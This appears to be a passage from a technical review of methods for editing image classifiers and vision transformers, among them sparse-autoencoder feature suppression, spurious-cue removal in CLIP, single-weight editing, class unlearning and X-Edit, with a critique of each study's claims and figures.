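In the two-channel network, sky contributes 6 to the airplane score and tail fin contributes 2. Suppose the feature's column has the entries 0.2 for sky and 0.8 for tail fin. The approximation gives a threshold of 8/2.8, or about 2.9. The exact threshold is 5, because the tail-fin contribution reaches zero at $\alpha = 1.25$ but the sky contribution doesn't reach zero until $\alpha = 5$. The prediction changes to "bird" much earlier, once $\alpha$ passes 0.625, where the airplane and bird scores are both 6.25. The threshold is therefore the value of $\alpha$ that removes all the evidence for a class, which can be much larger than the value that changes the label.

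Flovik describes the approximation as a lower bound, which is true only if every channel adds to the score. Suppose one channel contributes 10 and has an entry of 0.5, while another contributes −2 and has an entry of 1. The approximation then predicts that the score reaches zero at 2.7, but it actually reaches zero at 2.

Flovik tested the exact threshold and its approximation against the strength at which accuracy on the class falls to 50 per cent. All three values agreed fairly well on the ResNet-18. On a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the approximation was far too low because many factors had already reached zero by the exact threshold. Accuracy also halved well before the scores reached zero.

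Thresholds are also hard to compare between classes because the training loss does not fix the length of a dictionary column. Doubling a column and halving its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the threshold. A low threshold may therefore reflect a long column rather than a strong dependence. Ten autoencoders trained from different random starts gave nearly identical suppression curves, so the lengths seem stable between runs, but they could still differ between classes. Dividing every column by its length would solve this.

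Suppressing the dominant "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero on both architectures, with little effect on the other nine classes. Flovik reports similar results for the other classes but describes the transformer inconsistently. In one passage, accuracy falls to near zero for every class, while another mentions curves that level off above that. The batch size used to fine-tune the classifier also mattered. With batches of 8 to 16 pictures, the edit could suppress every class of the ResNet-18, but with batches of 64 to 128 it fully suppressed only some.

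These tests remove whole classes, which masking an output also does. A comparison with activation steering shows how little they can establish. Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the features while the network runs, and here it acts just before the head:

$$W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv)$$

Steering therefore changes only the constant term in each of the ten class scores. It suppressed churches about as well as SALVE did, so this test can't distinguish editing a feature from lowering the constant for "church".

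The "tower" feature is a better test of narrow suppression. It responds to churches and to petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches almost unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik suggests that the network relies on the feature to recognise older, column-shaped pumps but can recognise churches from other cues, such as steeples and stained glass. This is plausible, and measuring accuracy separately for column-shaped pumps and other pumps would test it.

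On CIFAR-100, the same type of autoencoder separated the classes less well. One feature responded to babies, boys and girls. Suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish worked at moderate strengths, but higher strengths also harmed other classes. Steering with the same feature gave nearly the same result, so Flovik attributes the problem to the autoencoder's dictionary of features rather than to the edit.

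### Removing misleading cues from CLIP

Joseph and colleagues worked on the vision transformer in CLIP, the caption-matching model. Their autoencoders turn 768 channels into 49,152 features. They split the training pictures into a set $D_A$ that shows the misleading cue and a set $D_{\bar A}$ that doesn't, and select the features

$$F = \left\{\, l \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{D_A}[f_l] > \mathbb{E}_{D_{\bar A}}[f_l] + \tau \,\right\}.$$

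They then set these features to zero in one layer while the network ran. They chose the threshold $\tau$ on validation images under two conditions. Under the strict condition, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed one, they put worst-group accuracy first and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4 per cent.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify gender, and blond hair was the misleading cue. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The table shows the results for the best layer in each setting, as percentages.

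| Setting | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, unedited | 92.8 | 77.8 |
| CelebA, strict | 93.6 | 81.1 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 94.7 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, unedited | 68.8 | 22.4 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 69.0 | 24.6 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 70.1 | 36.6 |

(The paper's summary table gives 72.0 per cent overall for the strict Waterbirds result. The full results show that this figure comes from a different autoencoder, with a worst-group accuracy of only 21.7 per cent.)

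Zeroing random features changed almost nothing, so the selection rule finds features that matter. Zeroing single neurons by the same rule raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to at most 80.6 per cent and had no effect on Waterbirds.

The gains from the strict edit are small, however. All the worst-group accuracies for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 pictures, of which the strict edit corrected six. Joseph and colleagues also picked the best of dozens of combinations of layer and autoencoder, apparently by their test results. The relaxed edit's gain of 16 pictures is more convincing. On Waterbirds, even the relaxed edit left the worst group's accuracy below the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

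The selection rule may partly explain this, because it can select features that track the label instead of the cue. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95 per cent of each appear on the matching background. A feature that is 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird then averages 0.95 on water and 0.05 on land. The difference is 0.9, so the rule would select this feature at any threshold below that, and zeroing it would remove information the network needs to tell the birds apart. Comparing the two backgrounds separately for each kind of bird would prevent this, since the difference would be zero.

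The same study's experiment on written words avoids the problem. CLIP may classify a picture as a tiger because someone has written "tiger" on it. To select the features involved, Joseph and colleagues compared ImageNet pictures with copies that differed only in having words added. They also included any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one, for a total of 495. Zeroing these features raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words from 54 to 79 per cent on one test set, and by six and four percentage points on two others. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. An existing defence that trains an extra token for the captions did better on two of the three sets.

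### One feature from one picture

The residual replacement model needs even less data to choose a feature. It starts from the class score for a single picture and uses gradients to estimate which three dictionary features in the last layer affect that score most. It then finds the three features in the previous layer with the largest estimated effect on those, and continues back to the first layer. For a picture of a freight car, the features it finds include graffiti, containers and wheels. A person then identifies graffiti as the misleading cue, and the network runs without that feature.

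*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests this on seven ImageNet classes, measuring the result by AUC. For the freight car class, for example, AUC is the probability that a picture of a freight car gets a higher "freight car" score than a picture with graffiti but no freight car. Suppressing one feature from one picture raised the average AUC over the seven classes from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. This was about four-fifths of the improvement achieved by SpuFix, which analyses all the training pictures of a class and reached 0.917.

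Earlier work had reported misleading cues for these seven classes, so the researchers knew what to look for. An unknown cue would be harder to recognise among the selected features. Damage to the edited classes could also go unnoticed in overall accuracy, since a loss of 14 points in each of the seven would lower it by only 0.1 points.

### Changing one connection

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, need no dictionary because they treat the cue as a fictitious class. They copy the network, give the copy a new last layer that classifies the cue, and train only that layer. They then score each connection $e$ in it for the cue $c$:

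$$\Gamma_c(e) = \frac{H(G(e))}{H(A(e))}\; G_c(e)\, A_c(e)$$

$A_c$ is the total activation on pictures of class $c$, and $G_c$ is the total size of the gradients. $H$ is the entropy over classes, which is high when the values are spread evenly. In the last layer, the gradient is the activation multiplied by the prediction error, so the score in effect counts activation twice.

The edit then changes the matching connection in the original network. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the vector of a class's weights and $w_j$ the selected one, the new value is

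$$w_j' = -\frac{\lVert \mathbf{w}\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}.$$

In the two-channel network, the airplane weights are 1 for sky and 4 for tail fin. The formula changes the tail fin weight from 4 to −0.5, which makes the new vector (1, −0.5, −1) perpendicular to the original (1, 4, −1). The −1 in each vector comes from writing the score as the equation of a plane.

Hakemi and colleagues argue that the classifier can then no longer distinguish pictures by that channel, but this would be true only if the weight were zero. With a weight of −0.5, the classifier still uses the channel, counting a tail fin as evidence against "airplane".

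The reversal can be extreme in a large network. If a class has 2,048 weights of 0.05 each, the formula replaces one of them with about −122. Hakemi and colleagues therefore also offer a partial edit, $r w_j' + (1-r)w_j$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. At $r = 0.13$, the new weight would still be about −16. Such a weight could reduce reliance on water by cancelling the evidence from other channels that respond to water, but it would not remove the cue from those channels.

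The reported gains are large for a ResNet-50. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3 to 93.2 per cent on Waterbirds, from 48.8 to 84.9 on CelebA, where the label was now hair colour and the cue was gender, and from 62.1 to 78.3 on MetaShift, which has cats and dogs against different backgrounds. A ViT-B/16 started higher and improved from 89.3 to 93.6 per cent on Waterbirds and from 94.1 to 95.4 on CelebA. These figures aren't comparable with the CLIP results, because CLIP wasn't trained on the Waterbirds or CelebA labels.

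Hakemi and colleagues list their method among those that need no group labels, but they choose $r$ by checking when a different group becomes the worst, which requires group labels for some pictures. In their comparison, the best results from methods that use such labels only for validation are 92.9, 88.3 and 78.3 per cent on the three datasets. Single-weight editing roughly matches these results on Waterbirds and MetaShift but falls behind on CelebA.

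Another test removes single digits from a network that labels handwritten digits as odd or even. The edit worked for every digit except 3, which Hakemi and colleagues suspect has no features of its own because it shares them with 8. With only two labels, accuracy is a poor sign of forgetting. If accuracy on fours fell to zero, the network would be calling every four odd, so it must still recognise fours. A network that had lost the digit should score about 50 per cent.

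### Why did removing aircraft features do so little?

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, got a very different result. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorted photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Its last stage outputs 768 channels at each of 49 positions, and the autoencoder had 8,192 features. Sharma picked eight features with recognisable content, such as landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows. The table shows the average effect on the 50 patches that activated each feature most.

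| Change | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blurring the patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blurring the 3 × 3 patches around it | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blurring a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Even the most influential of the eight, which responded to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747, lowered the logit by only 0.237 when set to zero everywhere.

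Sharma suggests that the network relies on many cues, so it can still recognise an aircraft when any one of them is missing. The results from SALVE fit this explanation, since removing the "tower" feature left the network able to recognise churches but not petrol pumps. The effect of blurring fits too, because blurring removes every cue in a region at once.

A poor dictionary could produce the same numbers. If the autoencoder splits landing gear into 30 features, setting one to zero leaves the other 29. The dictionary reproduced 99.8 per cent of the variance in the activations, but that is easy when many features can be active at once, and Sharma doesn't report how many were active per position. In the CLIP autoencoders of Joseph and colleagues, between 300 and 700 features were typically active on each patch, and suppressing written words took 495 features.

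Only averaging and the classification head follow the edit, so the network can do little to compensate for a missing feature. Each feature's direct contribution to the score must therefore be small. It is still unclear whether these contributions are separate cues or fragments of the same one.

Removing features in groups, which Sharma proposes as future work, could answer this. If removing all the landing-gear features together lowered the logit about as much as blurring the landing gear, the dictionary would have split one cue across several features. If the effect stayed small until features for several different parts were removed, the redundancy would be in the network itself.

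The choice of features and pictures probably explains some of the result as well. Sharma chose features for their appearance, not for their estimated effect on the class score as in the residual replacement model. The pictures were those that activated each feature most, and the network was probably confident about many of them. Blurring one patch lowered the logit almost five times as much as removing a feature everywhere, yet it changed only 1.5 per cent of predictions. The logit drop of 0.098 is therefore more informative than the absence of changed predictions.

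### Permanent edits and run-time edits

| Study | What it changes | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flovik | Weights of the classification head | Permanent |
| Hakemi and colleagues | One weight per class in the head | Permanent |
| Joseph and colleagues | Dictionary features in one layer | Run time |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | One dictionary feature in one layer | Run time |
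| Sharma | One dictionary feature in the last stage | Run time |

A permanent edit is included whenever the weights are shared, while a run-time edit is an extra step that anyone can delete. But both permanent methods here change only the head, so a newly trained head could use the cue again. Run-time edits in earlier layers, by contrast, change the input to later layers.

Some run-time edits can become permanent. Steering just before the head folds into the constants, as the equation above shows. Setting a dictionary feature to zero is harder to fold, because the amount to subtract depends on the picture:

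$$h' = h - d_l\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e_l^\top h + b_l)$$

Here $d_l$ is the feature's direction and $e_l$ its row in the autoencoder's encoder. No change to the next layer's weights can reproduce the ReLU, but an engineer could add the formula to the network as a small extra block with one hidden unit per suppressed feature. For the 495 features that respond to written words, this would add only about 1 per cent to the computation in CLIP's vision transformer. This method works for autoencoders with a ReLU, but not for those that keep only the largest few activations, because in those, whether a feature is active depends on all the others.

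## Do the edits carry over between convolutional networks and transformers?

Carrying an edit over can mean rerunning the same method on another kind of network, with new statistics and a new selection of parts, or applying the channels and factors found in one trained network to another. There is some evidence on the first, but no study of these methods tests the second. Pramanik and colleagues compute a new edit for every network, as do Hatami and colleagues. So do Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who correct errors in medical transformers in *X-Edit*. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate helper network for each of their two transformers to decide which weights to edit.

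### Moving an edit to another network

The order of a network's channels is arbitrary. If we swap the sky and tail-fin channels in the two-channel network, along with their weights, the classifier computes the same scores. Two ResNet-18s trained from different random starts may therefore detect tail fins in different channels, so a list of channels to weaken in one doesn't apply to the other. The number of channels can differ too. The small convolutional network of Hatami and colleagues has 128 channels before its classification head, and a ResNet-18 has 512.

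An edit might still survive translation. Suppose two networks have equally many channels and an invertible matrix $T$ turns the first network's features into the second's, so that $h_2 \approx T h_1$ on the same images. An edit that multiplies $h_1$ by $A$ then corresponds to multiplying $h_2$ by $TAT^{-1}$. If $A$ keeps one channel and multiplies the other by 0.4, and $T$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, then

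$$TAT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When carried over to the other network, attenuating one channel becomes an edit that mixes two. Projection carries over more naturally because it doesn't depend on the channel axes. Either edit would be easiest to try between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, since their channels may still correspond.

Even the errors an edit has to correct carry over only partly between models. Yang and colleagues collected pictures that the transformer ViT-B/16 tended to misclassify. When they filtered the collection for a smaller version, ViT-S/16, they kept all the AI-generated pictures but only 65 per cent of the natural ones.

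### From feature maps to tokens

Using the same editing method on a transformer first requires deciding what counts as a channel's value. In a convolutional network, Contrastive Subnet Erasure uses the average of each channel's grid. The transformer equivalent is the average of one coordinate over all the patch vectors, usually called tokens.

The selection uses these averages, but the folded edit acts at every position. Moving every position towards $\mu$ moves the average towards $\mu$ by the same fraction, as intended, but it also reduces the contrast between positions. For example, suppose a channel is 9.8 at the one position that shows a tail fin and zero at the other 48, so its average is 0.2. With a strength of 0.6 and a reference value of 0.2, the peak falls to 4.04 and the other positions rise to 0.12. The edit therefore also weakens information about where the tail fin is, which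 the selection didn't use.

Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and feeds the classification head. Its channels can have quite different averages from those of the patch tokens. If a channel averages 5 on the class token and 1 on 196 patch tokens, its overall average is 1.02. An edit with a strength of 0.6 would then pull the class token's value toward 1.02 on every image, lowering its average from 5 to 2.6. A separate reference value for the class token would prevent this, but the offset would then differ between tokens, so the next layer's constants, which are the same for every token, could not supply it.

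Swin-T, the transformer that Pramanik and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it has no class token. It averages its patch tokens before the head, much as a ResNet averages its grids, and its token grid shrinks from stage to stage while the number of channels grows. Good results on Swin-T would therefore be only weak evidence about transformers with a class token.

In a transformer, an edit meant to weaken a feature can also change which patches an attention head draws on, a complication that convolution doesn't have. The head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors computed from them, the query and the key, and then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If two patches have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Halving every value in both the query and the key divides the scores by four, and the weights become 0.62 and 0.38.

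### Where is folding exact?

Folding a scale and an offset into a plain linear layer is exact. Other structures that follow the edited channels cause different problems.

| What follows the edited channels | Scale | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or 1 × 1 convolution | Exact | Exact |
| Batch normalisation with fixed statistics | Exact | Exact |
| 3 × 3 convolution with zero padding | Exact | Wrong at the image border |
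| Layer normalisation | Not exact | Not exact |
| Shortcut without weights | No weights to edit | No constants to edit |

Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, is harmless because a trained network shifts and scales each channel by fixed amounts. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, calculates the amounts afresh for every token:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j - \bar h}{s(h)} + \eta_j$$

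Here $\bar h$ and $s(h)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the channels of that one token, and $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ are trained constants. Changing one channel changes $\bar h$ and $s(h)$, which in turn changes every other channel.

If a token has values (8, 4, 0, 0), every $\gamma_j$ is 1 and every $\eta_j$ is 0, normalisation gives (1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90). If an edit halves the first channel before normalisation, the result is (1, 1, −1, −1). The first channel's normalised value falls by only a third, and the second's more than triples, although the edit didn't change that channel. With (8, 0, 0, 0), halving the first channel has no effect on the normalised values. The change in each output depends on the token, so no fixed set of new weights can reproduce the edit's effect.

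Folding is exact if the edit comes after the normalisation, where the next operation is linear. It is also exact for the output of an attention head and for the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers, the pair of linear layers that processes each token separately after attention. UnAct edits these hidden neurons.

Shortcuts make the edit hard to fold into later weights in both architectures, because they send the same channels to several layers. In a plain transformer with 12 blocks, the output of block 4 feeds 17 later layers, counting the attention and feed-forward layers of eight blocks and the head. Folding the edit into all 17 would still not be exact. Suppose a channel is 3 after block 4, the next block adds 2, and the edit should multiply the 3 by 0.4. The following block should receive 0.4 × 3 + 2 = 3.2, but scaling that block's weights multiplies the whole sum, which gives 0.4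 × 5 = 2. An engineer could put the scale into the shortcut instead, but that adds an operation to the network.

Padding affects only the offset. A 3 × 3 convolution usually surrounds each grid with zeros, which the edit does not change. If the offset is 0.15 and all nine weights of a filter are 1, the folded constant is 9 × 0.15 = 1.35. But in a corner, only four of the nine positions lie inside the grid, so the correct amount is 0.60. On the 7 × 7 grids at the end of a ResNet-18, 24 of the 49 positions are on the border. Padding each channel with $-\beta\mu/(1-\beta)$ instead of zero would make the folding exact, because the scaled padding would cancel the excess.

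How much this matters depends on where the edit sits in each of the three networks that Pramanik and colleagues used:

- In EfficientNet-B0, the output of each stage goes only to a 1 × 1 convolution. Folding is exact there.
- In ResNet-18, the outputs of the first three stages go to a 3 × 3 convolution and to a shortcut that has weights of its own. The scale folds exactly if the engineer edits both, and the offset is wrong only at the border. The last stage feeds the head through an average, so folding is exact. Between the two blocks of a stage, however, the shortcut has no weights.
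- In Swin-T, layer normalisation follows every stage, so folding an edit to a stage's output can only be approximate.

Pramanik and colleagues call their channel-wise edit "architecture agnostic" and say it folds into existing weights without changing the network's structure. The supplement does not cover normalisation, shortcuts or padding. For Swin-T, the claim about folding is true only if they placed the edits at points where the next operation is linear. Comparing the folded network's scores with those of a network that applies the edit at run time would show the size of any error.

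### One set of settings for three networks

Contrastive Subnet Erasure used the same settings for ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and Swin-T. This is useful because tuning would require repeated tests on every new network. But all the experiments in the supplement that vary these settings use ResNet-18, so they can't show whether 85 per cent coverage is a good choice for the other two networks, or whether ranked selection beats random selection in them.

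Fixed settings also tend to produce weaker edits in wider layers, because the salience is spread over more channels. The last stages of EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-18 and Swin-T have 320, 512 and 768 channels. If the variance ratios averaged 5 in all three, a channel with the average score would lose 53, 39 and 27 per cent of its deviation. The edit would be weakest in Swin-T, the transformer, unless its ratios were higher, and Pramanik and colleagues don't report the ratios.

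### DAMP on three architectures

Hatami and colleagues ran DAMP, their projection built from class means, and eight other methods on a five-layer convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. In the transformer, DAMP's five stages are groups of consecutive blocks. When the next layer is linear, DAMP averages a pooled version of that layer's input.

The table gives retain accuracy after removing a single class of CIFAR-100. Forget accuracy was zero for every edited network in it.

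| Network | Unedited | Output masked | Selective Synaptic Dampening | SalUn | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 67.5 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 31.9 | 30.1 | 59.3 |
| Vision transformer | 48.1 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |

DAMP stays close to the unedited network on all three networks. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which compares squared gradients, loses almost half its retain accuracy on the ResNet-18 but only about two points on the transformer. It also worked on the five-layer network, which is convolutional, so these results don't show that it suits transformers better than convolutional networks.

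The ResNet-18 results look suspicious because two very different methods have almost the same retain accuracy on every dataset. Selective Synaptic Dampening involves no training, while SalUn fine-tunes half the weights for ten passes, but their respective accuracies are 65.1 and 64.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, 31.9 and 30.1 on CIFAR-100, and 25.5 and 26.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. Fine-tuning on random labels without SalUn's mask gave a retain accuracy of 58.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. Foster and colleagues, who developed Selective Synaptic Dampening, lost less than two points of accuracy when they removed "rocket" from a ResNet-18 with 100 classes. A shared fault, such as a worse starting network for these two runs, seems more likely than two different selection rules failing to the same degree.

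Hatami and colleagues also tuned every method, including DAMP's strength settings, for certain datasets and architectures, so the comparison partly reflects how well they tuned each one.

Each single-class result probably comes from one class, so another class could give different results. The results are supposed to be averages over five runs, but all the forget accuracies for CIFAR-100 are whole percentages, including 44, 38 and 27 for the unedited networks. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so an average over five classes would usually include a fraction of a per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 50 test images per class, the forget accuracies are all even, as they would be for a single class.

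The transformer is a weak test because it was a poor classifier to begin with. It scored 73.9 per cent on the retained classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 89.6 for the five-layer network. On Tiny-ImageNet it recognised only 20 per cent of the target class before any edit, so there was little for an edit to suppress.

Damage from an edit is also harder to see in a poorly trained network. Fine-tuning on random labels raised the transformer's retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.9 to 82.6 per cent. Masking the unwanted output raised it to 77.8 per cent, because the network had one class fewer to choose from. The remaining gain of about five points presumably came from the extra training, and it could conceal harm that the same method would do to a well-trained transformer. DAMP, which includes no training, reached 76.5 per cent, slightly below masking.

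DAMP failed most clearly on the five-layer network when several Tiny-ImageNet classes were removed at once. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 54.8 to 34.7 per cent, while it fell only from 53.3 to 52.1 on the ResNet-18 and from 37.5 to 37.4 on the transformer. A likely cause is that DAMP's last edit needs more channels than retained classes, but this network's head has only 128 input channels for 190 retained classes. The targets' residuals there should therefore be only rounding errors.

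DAMP ignores a residual only if it is shorter than $10^{-8}$, and errors in single-precision arithmetic are usually larger than that. The method would then stretch up to ten residuals that are only rounding error to unit length and remove them from the head's input. Results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation, because the retained averages there don't fill the 128 channels and the same network lost less than 0.2 points whether the edit removed one class or five. If rounding isn't the cause, the damage must come from the earlier edits.

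All these comparisons use accuracy, and masking does as well as DAMP on that measure. The tests of whether the features changed, including the selectivity scores, used only the five-layer network, which is also the only one of the three without shortcuts. In a ResNet or a transformer, DAMP edits one layer after each stage, and a shortcut can carry the target direction past that layer. Measuring selectivity on the other two networks would show whether the earlier edits still remove anything there.

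### Selecting attention heads

Unlike convolutional networks, transformers have attention heads, which an engineer can select individually for editing. A linear layer after the heads adds up their contributions, so the engineer can weaken one head by scaling down the weights that the layer applies to that head's output.

Some attention heads seem to specialise. *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (2023) used images with both a reliable cue and a misleading one. Heads that predicted the reliable cue well tended to predict the misleading one poorly, and vice versa. Even in a transformer with ordinary training, keeping only selected heads raised accuracy on test images where the misleading cue pointed to the wrong label. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) applies the idea to images with irrelevant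 axis labels, titles and colour bars, and suggests setting the output of problematic heads to zero.

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, used head selection to edit a model. They report that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more than the feed-forward layers do, whereas earlier methods, adapted from language models, edited the feed-forward layers. Their method finds the attention heads most responsible for a wrong prediction and removes the corresponding features. It then learns a projection matrix that adjusts the image's representation to balance correcting the error against preserving unrelated predictions. They report that the method outperforms existing ones on both similar errors and unrelated images.

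All three methods built for transformers, including this one, are for correcting errors. They succeed when the network gives the right label, which an edit can achieve by strengthening the correct cue or by weakening a misleading one. Huang and colleagues' method comes closest to suppression because it removes features.

### Learning which weights to edit

Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about where to edit. They fine-tuned groups of three consecutive layers in ViT-B/16 on 100 pictures of volleyballs that the model had labelled "basketball". Editing attention changed too many unrelated predictions. Editing the feed-forward layers of blocks 8 to 10 gave the best compromise.

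The two findings are compatible. If attention influences predictions more, retraining whole attention layers should also do more damage, whereas removing features from a few heads is a much smaller change. The volleyball test covers only one kind of error in one network, so the best blocks to edit may differ for other errors or networks.

A second network, called a hypernetwork, chooses which weights to edit within those three blocks. To train it, Yang and colleagues paste a patch of one picture onto another. The hypernetwork outputs a mask, and five steps of gradient descent change only the weights that the mask selects. Training rewards masks that bring the predictions for the patched picture back to those for the original, and penalises large masks. Training takes about nine hours on one graphics processor for ViT-B/16. To correct a real error, the method computes a mask for the misclassified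 picture and fine-tunes the selected weights on that picture.

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues has 2,354 natural and 1,952 AI-generated pictures, in 18 groups of similar errors. Most methods could correct the error on a single picture almost every time. It was much harder to correct the rest of the group without changing predictions for 2,071 unrelated pictures, which Yang and colleagues chose because the network was unsure about them. The learned masks gave the best compromise between these two goals.

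Random masks of the same size performed clearly worse only when the edit changed less than 1.65 per cent of the network's parameters. With larger masks, limiting the size of the edit evidently mattered more than choosing the right weights.

The same tests include ROME, a language-model editing method related to the rank-one edit that Santurkar and colleagues used on convolutional classifiers. It generalised poorly to other pictures with the same error. But Yang and colleagues applied it to the last block, outside the range that worked best for fine-tuning, which may partly explain the poor result. They leave tests of their own method on convolutional networks and Swin transformers to future work.

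### Editing within a null space

X-Edit uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Liu and colleagues add noise to the patch tokens of a misclassified image, then restore the original feed-forward activations in one layer at a time. They edit the three layers where restoring the activations most increases the probability of the correct label. The technique comes from work on language models, where the original run normally gives the right answer, but in X-Edit the original run gives the wrong one. The layers it selects are therefore not necessarily those where an edit could correct the error.

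The edit itself has an exact formula. Let the columns of $K_0$ be a layer's class-token inputs for 500 correctly classified training images, called anchors. An eigendecomposition of $K_0K_0^\top$ finds the directions that these inputs hardly use, with eigenvalues below 0.01, and $P$ projects onto them. For any change $\Delta W$ to the weights,

$$(W + \Delta W P)K_0 \approx WK_0.$$

The equation would be exact if the eigenvalues were zero. X-Edit then uses least squares to find the $\Delta W$ that best produces the desired outputs on the misclassified images. It penalizes the size of the change and any disturbance to earlier corrections.

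This covers only the tokens in $K_0$, which are all class tokens, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a mathematical guarantee that the edit preserves what the network has learned. The edited layer also processes every patch token. If the layer isn't in the last block, later attention can carry changes in the patch tokens back to the class token, even for the anchor images. Images outside the anchor set have no guarantee.

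X-Edit was tested on six medical tasks. Each cell shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the number of errors corrected.

| Task | Test images | Fine-tuning | Learned masks | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | −0.94; 14 of 14 | −3.27; 12 of 14 | −0.36; 14 of 14 |
| Skin lesions | 2,005 | −4.04; 93 of 93 | −28.38; 77 of 93 | −1.00; 92 of 93 |
| Abdominal organs | 17,778 | −0.03; 3 of 3 | +0.06; 3 of 3 | +0.23; 3 of 3 |
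| Retina | 400 | −3.50; 38 of 38 | −9.25; 27 of 38 | −0.50; 38 of 38 |
| Liver fibrosis, first task | 141 | −29.79; 11 of 11 | −33.33; 6 of 11 | −5.68; 11 of 11 |
| Liver fibrosis, second task | 141 | −56.74; 8 of 8 | 0.00; 1 of 8 | −4.25; 8 of 8 |

X-Edit corrects almost every error and usually does the least damage. The comparison with learned masks is somewhat unfair, because Yang and colleagues designed their method to correct one picture at a time and left batches to future work. On the first liver task, X-Edit corrected 11 errors but lost eight correct answers on the test images. On the second, it lost six.
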